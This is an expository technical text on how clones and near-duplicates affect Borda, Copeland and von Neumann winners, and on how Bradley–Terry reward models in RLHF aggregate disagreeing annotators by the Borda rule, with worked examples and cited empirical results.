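A Borda winner is safe from cloning exactly when it has row dominance, because row dominance is equivalent to having the highest score under every opponent distribution. The winner is therefore safe when a single Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences, but cloning can change it when several groups of judges follow different models. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three such groups. On average, a beats b with probability 0.64, b beats c with probability 0.64, and c beats a with probability 0.55. The Borda winner is a, but adding one clone of c makes b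 the winner.

### Cloning one member of a cycle

Adding a duplicate option can change the Copeland winners when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three are Copeland winners with one win each. Adding a clone of A gives C a second win, because C beats both A and its clone. A, its clone and B have one win each, so C becomes the only Copeland winner.

The clone also introduces a tie, so the result depends on how the score counts ties. Dudík and colleagues work through a version with K further options that all lose to A, B and C. The table gives the three Copeland scores from the first section after A is cloned. The middle score includes each option's tie with itself.

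| | options beaten | beaten or tied | wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its clone | K + 1 | K + 3 | K |
| B | K + 1 | K + 2 | K − 1 |
| C | K + 2 | K + 3 | K + 1 |

C wins alone on the first and third scores and shares first place with A and the clone on the second. B is no longer a winner on any of the three, although its results against A and C have not changed. Dudík and colleagues consider this a serious problem for their setting, because a large class of policies may contain many that make identical choices.

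Clones can have a larger effect on the previous section's five-option matrix, where option 4 was both the Copeland and the Borda winner. Adding two clones of option 1 makes option 3 the only Copeland winner, with four wins to option 4's three. Option 5, which had the lowest Borda score before the cloning, becomes the Borda winner because it beats each of the three copies of option 1 with probability 0.975. The von Neumann winner still gives probability 1/3 each to option 2, option 3 and the copies of option 1 combined.

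### Why exact clones don't affect the von Neumann winner

If an option is cloned, splitting its weight in any von Neumann winner between the two copies gives another von Neumann winner, whatever the split. The copies have identical win probabilities, so the new mixture does as well as before against every original option, and as well against the clone as against the option it copies. Conversely, merging the copies' weights and leaving the other weights unchanged turns any von Neumann winner of the matrix with the clone into one for the original matrix.

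Social choice theorists usually define clones more broadly, as options that every voter ranks next to one another, even if voters prefer one clone to another. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) describes a property called composition-consistency that covers this case. It requires that the other options keep their weights and that the clones divide their combined weight as they would if they were the only options. For example, if two thirds of voters prefer b to its clone b′, b gets all of the two options' combined weight in the von Neumann winner.

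Brandl and Brandt prove that, given a few mild conditions and an unlimited supply of possible options, choosing the von Neumann winner is the only rule that is both immune to clones and population-consistent. Population-consistency means that if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group would choose it too. Borda is population-consistent but not immune to clones. Under the same mild conditions, no rule that selects options without assigning them probabilities can have both properties.

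This is a strong argument for the von Neumann winner only if population-consistency matters. If it doesn't, there are other rules, such as ranked pairs, which accepts majority results from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Ranked pairs always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and exact clones don't affect it.

Inferior copies don't affect the von Neumann winner's other weights either. Khalaf and colleagues prove this for a lottery that guards against several possible preference matrices at once, and their argument also covers the ordinary von Neumann winner. If a copy does no better than the original against any opponent, moving the copy's weight to the original never makes the lottery do worse. A copy can change the other options' weights only if it does better than the original against at least one opponent.

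### Near-clones can move all the weight

Real duplicates are rarely exact, and a slight difference can be enough to change the von Neumann winner completely. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, gives a construction that works for any odd number of voters from three up. With 1,001 voters, it is:

- 500 rank the options A, B, C;
- 500 rank them C, B, A;
- 1 ranks them A, C, B.

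With only B and C, C wins by 501 votes to 500 and gets all the von Neumann weight. A is almost a clone of B, since all but one voter rank the two next to each other. But A beats both B and C by 501 votes to 500, so adding A moves all the weight from C to A. With more voters, A can be as close to a clone of B as we like, and the result is the same. The Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners also switch from C to A. Delemazure proves that every rule that follows the majority when there are two options is vulnerable to near-clones, however close they are.

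This example depends on B and C being almost tied. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. Add a near-clone of A that ties with A, beats B with probability 0.6 and loses to C with probability 0.59. All of A's weight moves to the near-clone, which does at least as well as A against every option and better against C. The other weights change only slightly, with B's falling from 0.333 to 0.310 and C's rising from 0.333 to 0.345.

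The effect on B and C shrinks to zero as the near-clone approaches an exact clone, and the same holds for any matrix with a single von Neumann winner. This follows from a form of continuity that *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* requires of every rule it considers: if the matrices approach a limit and their winning lotteries do too, the limiting lottery wins for the limiting matrix. With an exact clone, the other options can only have their original weights, so a close enough near-clone must leave those weights nearly unchanged. But no single degree of closeness is enough for every matrix, so Halpern and colleagues are right to warn that even an arbitrarily precise near-clone can affect the lottery.

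The old lottery remains a good choice even when adding a near-clone changes the weights sharply. If the near-clone's win probability against every other option is within ε of the original's, and the near-clone and the original are within ε of a tie, then the old lottery wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons with the near-clone. In the example with 1,001 voters, C loses to the newly added A by a single vote.

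### Why language models produce near-duplicates

Sampling several answers to a prompt from one language model tends to produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model's probability often concentrates on a few kinds of answer. The same answer can then appear in different words, in a different order or at greater length. Developers can merge identical texts before training, but these variants are harder to detect.

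The number of variants depends on how developers sample and filter the answers as well as on what people prefer. Suppose a model has three substantively different answers to a question, with the win probabilities in this section's first matrix. Answer 1 is the Borda winner if the model gives answer 3 in 30 per cent of samples, but answer 2 is the winner if that share rises to half. This matters for best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps one, if the selection method scores each answer against the rest of the batch.

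Delemazure measured the effect of clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other, in an experiment on group deliberation. In each of 2,581 cases, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to combine their opinions. At least one pair of statements were clones in 36.5 per cent of cases, compared with 17.3 per cent for random rankings. This was partly because the statements were often similar and partly because people agreed with each other. If all five people have the same ranking, every two neighbouring statements count as clones, even if their content is quite different.

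Removing one statement changed whether the Borda winner came from inside or outside the pair for 9 per cent of these clone pairs and 29 per cent of near-clones, which four of the five people ranked next to each other. The ranked pairs method did better, at zero for exact clones and 17 per cent for near-clones. These figures include changes in which statements tied for first place. Such changes can easily happen with only five voters.

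### A loss that gives near-duplicates less weight

Because Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda scores, duplicates can also change which answer a reward model scores highest. Procaccia and colleagues propose a modified training loss to prevent this. It works as follows:

- Represent every possible response as a point in a space S, for example by using an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text.
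- Give each option i in the data a weight u(i), equal to the share of S that is closer to i than to any other option. Points at equal distances count equally towards each of the nearest options.
- Choose the scores r that minimise the loss below.

−Σ u(i) u(j) p(i,j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)) + (λ/2) Σ u(i) r(i)²

Here σ is the logistic function, the first sum runs over all pairs of options, and λ > 0 controls the penalty on large scores. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with a penalty. Options in a crowded part of S get small weights, so comparisons involving them count for less.

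The resulting scores rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores when opponents are drawn from u. This distribution is spread evenly over S, however many times each answer appears in the data.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that a new option close enough to an existing one gets almost the same score and barely changes the other options' scores. How close it must be depends on the options already present and on how much change is acceptable. The proof assumes that each annotator's preferences vary smoothly across S and that the data contain the true win probability for every pair. The second assumption is unrealistic if developers generate new responses for each comparison, since each response then appears only once.

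The guarantee applies to the scores, so the winner can still change if two scores are close. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three points on a unit square, which we can combine with this section's first matrix. With option 1 at (0,0), option 2 at (1,0) and option 3 at (1,1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Option 3's weight is below the 40 per cent threshold, so option 1 wins. An exact clone would share option 3's weight and change nothing. But a near-copy at (0.9,1) with the same win probabilities as option 3 brings their combined weight to 0.42, so option 2 wins. If the near-copy were half as far from option 3, option 1 would still win narrowly.

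The choice of distance matters even without copies. If a different embedding put option 3 closest to half of S, option 2 would win from the start. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method replaces the task of detecting duplicates with the task of specifying which responses count as close.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and judge them as three types of visitor. The visitors' tastes formed a cycle, in which most preferred romance to art, art to food and food to romance. A second data set, also of 1,000 comparisons, added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-clones of those about food. With the ordinary loss, romance had the highest average score on the first data set and art had the highest on the second. This fits the theory, because art beats food and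 so gains from extra copies of it. With the weighted loss, the average scores hardly changed.

The test shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers to this prompt may not divide so sharply by topic. They also had to choose S. They first used a 1,500-dimensional cube, much of which may not correspond to any reasonable description of Paris. When they limited S to points with coordinates closer to those of the actual descriptions, romance still had the highest score on both data sets.

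## How often the winners overlapped among 136 search rankers

Most of the matrices so far are constructed examples, which show that the winners can differ but not how often they do. Two papers from 2015 counted this on web-search data. *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, by Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, measured how often the Copeland, von Neumann and Borda winners overlapped, and Dudík and colleagues looked more closely at which options the von Neumann winner includes.

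### The rankers and the simulated clicks

The options are 136 rankers built from MSLR, a Microsoft data set in which experts judged how relevant documents are to search queries. Each ranker sorts documents by only one of the data set's 136 features, such as PageRank, so it is much cruder than a real search engine.

To compare two rankers, Zoghi and colleagues merged the two lists of results into one and used a simulated user's clicks to infer which ranker was better. The user followed an "informational" model, which represents someone who wants to learn about several aspects of a topic and tends to keep reading after finding a highly relevant document. They compared each of the 9,180 pairs 400,000 times, so the standard error of a win rate near 1/2 is 0.08 percentage points, and sampling noise could reverse only very narrow wins.

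These comparisons gave a single matrix for all 136 rankers. For each size from 1 to 136, Zoghi and colleagues then drew 10,000 random subsets and treated each as a separate problem. The table gives the percentage of matrices in which two definitions shared a winner. It includes the random-walk method that also picked option 4 in the five-option matrix.

| | von Neumann | Borda | random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
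| Copeland | 99.94% | 51.49% | 56.15% |
| von Neumann | | 77.66% | 82.11% |
| Borda | | | 94.81% |

The Copeland and von Neumann winners nearly always overlapped, but the Borda winner was a Copeland winner only about half the time. The von Neumann winner gave positive probability to every Copeland winner in 94.2 per cent of matrices and excluded all of them, as in the five-option matrix, in only 0.06 per cent.

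### What counts as an overlap

The von Neumann winner is a distribution, so Zoghi and colleagues counted an overlap whenever its support included the other definition's winner. This test is easier to meet than a match between two single choices. In the three-option cycle with unequal margins, for example, every pair of definitions would count as overlapping, although the von Neumann winner assigns the Borda winner, A, a probability of only one in six.

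Borda overlapped more often with the von Neumann winner than with the Copeland winner, partly because the von Neumann winner's support is a larger set. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Copeland and von Neumann winners are the same option, so Borda overlaps with both or with neither. The difference between 77.66 and 51.49 per cent can therefore come only from matrices without a Condorcet winner. In at least 26 per cent of all matrices, there was no Condorcet winner and the Borda winner was in the von Neumann winner's support but was not a Copeland winner.

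The percentages also don't measure how much the choice of winner matters when the winners differ. The Borda winner had no von Neumann weight in 22 per cent of matrices, and each of those matrices counts the same whether the Borda winner lost to the mixture by a tenth of a percentage point or by twenty points.

### Why Borda differs from the other two

With many options, the Borda score depends mostly on margins against weak opponents. Suppose that in a subset of 68 rankers, half the full set, ranker i beats ranker j 55 per cent of the time. This adds 0.55 to i's Borda score and 0.45 to j's, giving i an advantage of 0.10. But j still gets the higher Borda score if its win rate against the other 66 rankers is on average just over 0.15 percentage points higher than i's.

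Such small differences rarely affect the Copeland score. If i and j both beat a weak ranker, each gets one win, whatever the margins. The von Neumann winner depends on margins, but a ranker that loses to every option in the mixture doesn't affect the weights. Results among the strongest rankers therefore largely determine both the Copeland and the von Neumann winners. In line with this, Dudík and colleagues found that the options in the von Neumann winner's mixture tended to lose to few others.

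Neither paper tests this explanation directly, but the random-walk results fit it. A ranker's random-walk score is in effect a Borda score that gives somewhat more weight to strong opponents. The random walk agreed with Borda in almost 95 per cent of matrices, and it overlapped with the other two definitions slightly more often than Borda did.

A random walk can instead be designed to favour the Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) use a walk that either stays where it is or moves from the loser of a pair to the winner, with larger margins making a move more likely. A Condorcet winner has no outgoing moves, so the walk eventually ends there. Across more than 20,000 real elections and polls, the walk ranked the Condorcet winner first whenever there was one, even when it restarted at a random option 15 per cent of the time.

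The disagreement matters to anyone who uses Borda because it is convenient. Zoghi and colleagues pointed out in a 2013 paper that finding a Borda winner doesn't require a special dueling-bandit method. An ordinary bandit algorithm, which learns from a separate reward for each option, can find one if each trial compares the chosen option with a random opponent. On the search data, almost half the time this approach would lead to a ranker that isn't a Copeland winner.

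### Why the mixtures were small

Among more than a million matrices, Dudík and colleagues found no von Neumann winner that spread its probability over more than five rankers, though in principle it could include all 136. The great majority included one or three, and fewer than 0.03 per cent included five.

The absence of even numbers is what the algebra predicts. A von Neumann winner ties with every option in its support, so its weights solve a set of equations in which each expected margin is zero. With two options, this requires the two to tie. With four, it requires

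m(1,2)m(3,4) − m(1,3)m(2,4) + m(1,4)m(2,3) = 0,

which holds only by coincidence. The first section's example with several von Neumann winners, in which option D joined a three-option cycle, was such a coincidence. With an odd number of options, the equations always have a non-zero solution, because m(i,j) = −m(j,i), although the solution may include negative weights.

The supports were so small, which the algebra doesn't explain, because real rankers differ in quality. The best ones beat most of the rest, so only a few remain in contention. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) cites a 1995 result by Fisher and Ryan that if a coin toss decided which option wins each pair, the equilibrium based only on who beats whom would include half the options on average. For 136 rankers, that would be 68. The paper also cites a 2016 finding by Brandt and Seedig that most methods for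 choosing from a tournament were much more selective under realistic models of preferences than under coin tosses.

### One matrix and one kind of user

The million matrices all come from the same table of 136 rankers, so they are not independent tests. Two random subsets of 100 rankers have about 74 in common. At size 136, all 10,000 samples are identical. A few strong rankers could therefore account for much of the 51 per cent figure, and another set of rankers might give a very different figure.

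The percentages also combine matrices of all sizes. Half of the matrices have more than 68 options, so we can learn little from the percentages about a choice among four or five. Dudík and colleagues found that the number of rankers affects how often the von Neumann winner includes every Copeland winner.

The choice of click model matters too. Zoghi and colleagues also mention a "perfect" model, which represents an idealised user who examines every document, and a "navigational" model. Under either model, the full set of 136 rankers has a Condorcet winner. Any subset that contains that ranker has the same Condorcet winner, so its Copeland and von Neumann winners must agree. Across all sizes, a given ranker appears in about half of the random subsets.

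Dudík and colleagues chose the informational model because they consider it more realistic than the perfect model. Zoghi and colleagues suggest that it produces more cycles because its users look further down the list. Both claims are reasonable, but the win rates still come from simulated users. The finding that Borda often disagrees with Copeland is therefore better evidence about large sets of crude rankers than about preferences in general.

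### Later counts on other data

Later studies of human preferences and other real rankings cover fewer of the four definitions. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats data such as sports results, music charts and city rankings as elections, typically with about 15 candidates. A Condorcet winner existed in 86 per cent of them, and Borda chose it in 88 per cent of those cases. Together, these figures mean that Borda agreed with both Copeland and the von Neumann winner in at least 76 per cent of all the elections. Among search rankers, Borda and Copeland agreed in only 51 per cent of cases, perhaps partly because there were more weak candidates to influence the Borda score.

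Agreement varied a lot with the source of the data. Borda chose the Condorcet winner least often on Formula 1 results, 77 per cent of the time. In elections without a Condorcet winner, agreement between most pairs of voting rules was 27 to 48 percentage points lower than in the whole collection. Borda and Copeland still agreed regularly in those elections, while rules based on voters' first choices formed a separate group.

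The Copeland and von Neumann winners have even fewer chances to differ in political elections. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in 99.6 per cent of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and 98.7 per cent of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.6 per cent of 22,309 internet polls.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examines four matrices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of two AI models. The matrices cover text, image generation, vision and web search. All four have a Condorcet winner, although none is strongly transitive. In each, some model beats another without having a higher Borda score, but the examples listed in the paper all involve models below the Condorcet winner.

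The image-generation matrix has eight models, A to H. Model A does better than every other model against each opponent, so it has row dominance and wins under all four definitions. The paper's summary table marks an equivalent condition as violated, but the printed matrix satisfies it. Without A, the definitions would not all give the same winner. The next table shows the four strongest of the remaining seven models.

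| | against B | against C | against D | against E | against F | against G | against H | options beaten | Borda score | von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.563 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 5 | 0.550 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.557 | 0.2 |
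| E | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 3 | 0.553 | 0 |

C is the Copeland winner, and B is the Borda winner because it does better than C against F, G and H. The von Neumann winner mixes B, C and D, which form a cycle. By the 2015 method of counting, it overlaps with both the Copeland and Borda winners, which don't overlap with each other. But the choice among them matters little, because none of B, C and D loses to any of the seven by more than 52 to 48. With 1,000 votes per pair, the standard error of each win rate would be about 1.6 percentage points, so the disagreement could easily disappear with more votes.

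The von Neumann winner can also be a single model in a large pool of human votes. Khalaf and colleagues computed it from votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and it put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Voters still disagreed. For the five pairs of models on which language groups differed most, two voters from different groups had a 42 to 47 per cent chance of belonging to groups that preferred opposite models. The mixture with the best guarantee in each of four language groups included four models.

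## A reward model trained on annotators who disagree

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback choose among these winners, but rarely on purpose. In the standard method, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model so that the differences between its scores predict the annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. This procedure treats annotators as noisy observers of a single scale of quality. If the annotators actually have different preferences, fitting the scores combines those preferences into one ranking by the Borda rule.

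### Five annotators and three responses

Suppose three of five annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with probability 0.6, so it is the Condorcet winner and therefore the only Copeland and von Neumann winner. But all five annotators prefer B to C, which gives B the highest Borda score, 0.7, against 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C.

No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these probabilities. A beats B as often as it beats C, so B and C would need the same score, yet B always beats C. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set B's score to 0. The best fit, found numerically, then gives A a score of −0.31 and C a score of −1.55.

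| | share of annotators | reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A beats C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B beats C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The reward model predicts that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of annotators prefer A. More data would not help, because the model was already fitted to the exact probabilities. Its predictions are wrong for every pair, but each option's predicted win probability is correct when averaged over its two opponents. These averages are the Borda scores, which are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C.

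The reversal can occur without a unanimous pair, even when all the comparisons are close. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), A beats both rivals with probability 0.525 and B beats C with probability 0.622. The fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks above A.

### Why the scores follow Borda

Suppose annotators compare every pair of K responses equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score. The Bradley–Terry loss is

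L(r) = −Σ p(i,j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. The scores that minimise this loss put the responses in order of their Borda scores. The proof is short:

- The derivative of L with respect to r(i) is the sum of σ(r(i) − r(j)) − p(i,j) over all other responses j. At the minimum this is zero, so i's predicted win probabilities have the same sum as its actual ones, which is K − 1 times its Borda score.
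- Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(j)) over all K responses. For j = i the term is σ(0) = 1/2, so f(r(i)) is 1/2 plus K − 1 times i's Borda score.
- The function f is the same for every response and strictly increasing. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof assumes that the loss has a finite minimum. There is no such minimum if the responses split into two groups and every member of one always beats every member of the other, because widening the gap between the groups always lowers the loss. Adding a penalty of (λ/2) Σ r(i)², with λ > 0, guarantees a minimum. The penalty also adds λt to f, which remains strictly increasing, so the order of the scores still matches Borda.

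If developers instead draw the responses from a distribution q, the same argument gives the Borda score under q, with self-comparisons counted as 1/2. In ordinary training, q depends on what the language model tends to write, so near-duplicates count several times unless developers reweight them.

Ernst Zermelo first published the equality between predicted and actual averages in 1929, in a paper on tournament results. Halpern and colleagues trace its later history. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech restated it. All five assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the probabilities, in which case all four winners agree. Lowell Anderson and three colleagues stated the result about Borda order in nearly its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied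 it to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the theorem to study hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or a lapse of attention. If each response's utility depends on the hidden context, p(i,j) is the probability that response i has higher utility than response j when the context is drawn at random. The learned scores then follow the Borda scores of this matrix, whatever the source of the disagreement.

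The reward model ranks responses in the same order as average utility if the hidden context adds independent noise from one common distribution to every response. This is the common-link case, in which all four winners agree. Otherwise the two orders may differ. In one of the paper's examples, response A has a utility of 10 for 60 per cent of people and 0 for the rest, B has a utility of 3 for 90 per cent and 1 for the rest, and C has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. The reward model nevertheless puts B first, because B's Borda score is 0.65 and A's is 0.60.

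Comparisons can't determine average utility in general, so this fault is not unique to Borda. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, the second response's average utility would fall from 1 to −1, but the population would still split evenly between the two responses.

Borda ignores how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Each annotator in effect gives a response a score equal to the share of other responses they consider worse, and the Borda score is the average over annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour leaving it out, although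 the information matters a great deal to the minority who need it. If the only options are to include it or leave it out, all four definitions give the same winner, so replacing Borda with one of the others would not help those students.

They also tested reward models on data with two conflicting objectives. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model, on comparisons labelled for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for a mixture of the two. They then gave each reward model 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. In each pair, one response was safe and the other complied with the prompt.

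| training labels | preferred the harmful response | accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A variant predicted a distribution of scores for each response and scored the response by the bottom percentile. This lowered the 25.1 per cent to 13.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by two points.

The experiment shows that hidden context can matter, but it is weaker evidence of how much it matters in ordinary training. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which objective the annotators had followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data for the opposite objective. The result also doesn't count against Borda in particular, because when half the labels follow each objective, a pair on which the objectives disagree is close to a tie, and a majority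 vote would not settle it either.

### Majority-vote labels turn Borda into Copeland

Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues list several prominent projects that do this, treating the minority's labels as noise. Discarding these labels changes the voting rule, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

The majority vote turns every probability into 1 or 0. Borda and Copeland then give the same order, as they did in the five-option matrix without its margins. By the theorem, the reward model therefore ranks responses by their Copeland scores. In the five-annotator example, the new Borda scores are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so A comes first. The loss has no finite minimum because A always beats the others, but with λ = 0.1 the fitted scores are 1.76, 0 and −1.76.

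Like the Copeland score, this method always ranks a Condorcet winner first but ignores the size of majorities. It also needs enough labels per pair to find the majority. Suppose each of the three pairs gets one label from a randomly chosen annotator. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.36, B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.40, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. B is therefore more likely than A to rank first alone. With three independent labels per pair and a majority vote, A's probability rises to 0.42 and B's falls to 0.35.

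Developers could instead train a model to predict the probability for each pair, then apply a voting rule to the predictions. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this would let developers switch between Borda and Copeland without retraining. They still couldn't use some rules, such as choosing the response that the most annotators rank first. If two annotators rank three responses B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair is tied. The same is true if they rank them A, B, C and C, B, A, but the first choices are different. Among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, only Borda can be computed from pairwise probabilities.

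### How a small difference in scores becomes a large one in outputs

The last stage of training maximises the expected score minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the base model's. If the language model can represent any distribution, the solution is

new probability of i ∝ base probability of i × e^(β r(i)).

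A larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the base model produces A, B and C equally often, and the scores are fitted to the five annotators' original labels.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 51.3% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 17.9% | 82.1% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 95.5% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 99.8% | under 0.01% |

At β = 10, the difference of 0.31 between the scores of A and B multiplies the odds of B over A by 21. The language model then gives B in nearly every answer, although most annotators prefer A. A would stay more common only if the base model had produced A more than 21 times as often as B.

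Such concentration also happens when the voting rules agree on the winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses that divide annotators almost evenly. Without a penalty, the language model always gives the slightly more popular one. With a penalty, the effect can still be large. A 51 per cent majority produces fitted scores that differ by only 0.04, but if the base model produces both responses equally often, the majority's choice makes up 60 per cent of outputs at β = 10 and 98 per cent at β = 100. The Borda ranking determines which response gains, and the strength of the penalty determines by how much.

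Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. It uses the same loss but replaces the score with the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the base probability, divided by β. If the model can represent any distribution, the probabilities of the responses with the highest Borda scores again grow by the largest factor.

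Training also changes the mix of opponents that determines the Borda scores. If C makes up a share q of the responses, A's Borda score minus B's is 0.1 − 0.5q, counting self-comparisons as 1/2. B therefore leads when C makes up a third of the responses, and A leads once C's share drops below a fifth. Even at β = 1, training reduces C's share to 10.9 per cent. If the developers then collected new comparisons from the updated model and fitted a new reward model to them, A would have the highest score, even though the annotators and their preferences had not changed.

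### When the reward model can't score each response separately

In the theorem, every response has its own score, but a real reward model computes scores from features that responses share, so raising one score also changes others. Suppose the features don't distinguish B from C in the five-annotator example. B and C must then have equal scores, and since A beats each of them with probability 0.6, the best fit puts A ahead by 0.41. A, the Condorcet winner, ranks first, but only because the features don't capture a difference between B and C that all five annotators see.

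*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from merging responses that annotators tell apart, and the other from preferences that no scores can reproduce, such as cycles. Richer features merge fewer responses but can expose more cycles. In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. If the features merge two of the responses, all the loss comes from merging, and if they separate all three, it all comes from the cycle. The total loss is the same because the best fit gives all three responses equal scores in both cases. With unlimited data and no restriction on how the model turns features into scores, richer features can't make the best fit worse, because the scores don't have to depend on the added features. On real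 data, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest loss at an intermediate number of features, probably because of limits on the data or the model.

A reward model whose score must be a weighted sum of fixed features can even reverse a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses. It can't happen with free scores if each annotator has a consistent ranking. An annotator who ranks i above j also ranks i above everything they rank below j, so if all annotators rank i above j, i has the higher Borda score.

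Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the counterexample, which works as follows with a 60–40 split:

- Each response has two features. A group of 60 per cent of annotators prefers a higher sum of the two, while the other 40 per cent prefer a lower first feature and ignore the second.
- Three responses have features (2,1), (1,1) and (0,0). The larger group ranks them in that order and the smaller group in the reverse order. The best-fitting score is 0.27 times the first feature, with no weight on the second.
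- Add a near-copy of each response. Give the copy of (0,0) a slightly lower first feature, and raise its second feature by slightly more than that. Both groups prefer this copy to the original.
- If the changes are small enough, the weights hardly move. The score still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so the copy gets a lower score than the original.

The unanimous pair has little influence on the weights because its two responses have nearly identical features, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. The groups' disagreement over the other responses determines the weights.

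A more flexible reward model does not rule out the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their examples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the examples use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models. The examples are worst cases, so they don't show how often a large reward model overrides a unanimous preference.

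Large groups of annotators rarely agree perfectly. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that perfect agreement matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is better than another by all three principles could still get the lower score.

Better-balanced data can make a weighted-sum reward respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it does so if the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Developers can rescale the lengths, but covering every direction may require new comparisons. Even with such data, the reward can contradict the majority's order. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a defect. If two groups want different things, a reward that follows the majority switches completely from one group's preferences to the other's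 when the first group's share falls from 51 to 49 per cent. A compromise between the groups may be better.

### Broad acceptability

A similar argument supports Borda in the five-annotator example. Two annotators rank A last, but nobody ranks B last. B's average rank is 1.6 and A's is 1.8. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses that many people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority strongly supports and everyone else strongly opposes. This is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that gives similar answers to millions of people, especially if the two annotators who rank A last find it offensive or dangerous.

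But the ranking doesn't show whether they do. They may think all three responses are good and A is slightly worse than the other two. The three annotators who put A first may care much more about the choice than the other two annotators, in which case B is the worse compromise. Halpern and colleagues also cite the classic criticism that rewarding broad acceptability favours bland responses over distinctive ones. A language model trained this way may learn to give answers that few people would choose, even though few dislike them.

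Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three annotators who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and A comes first. With majority-vote labels, they would have no need to lie, because A was already first.

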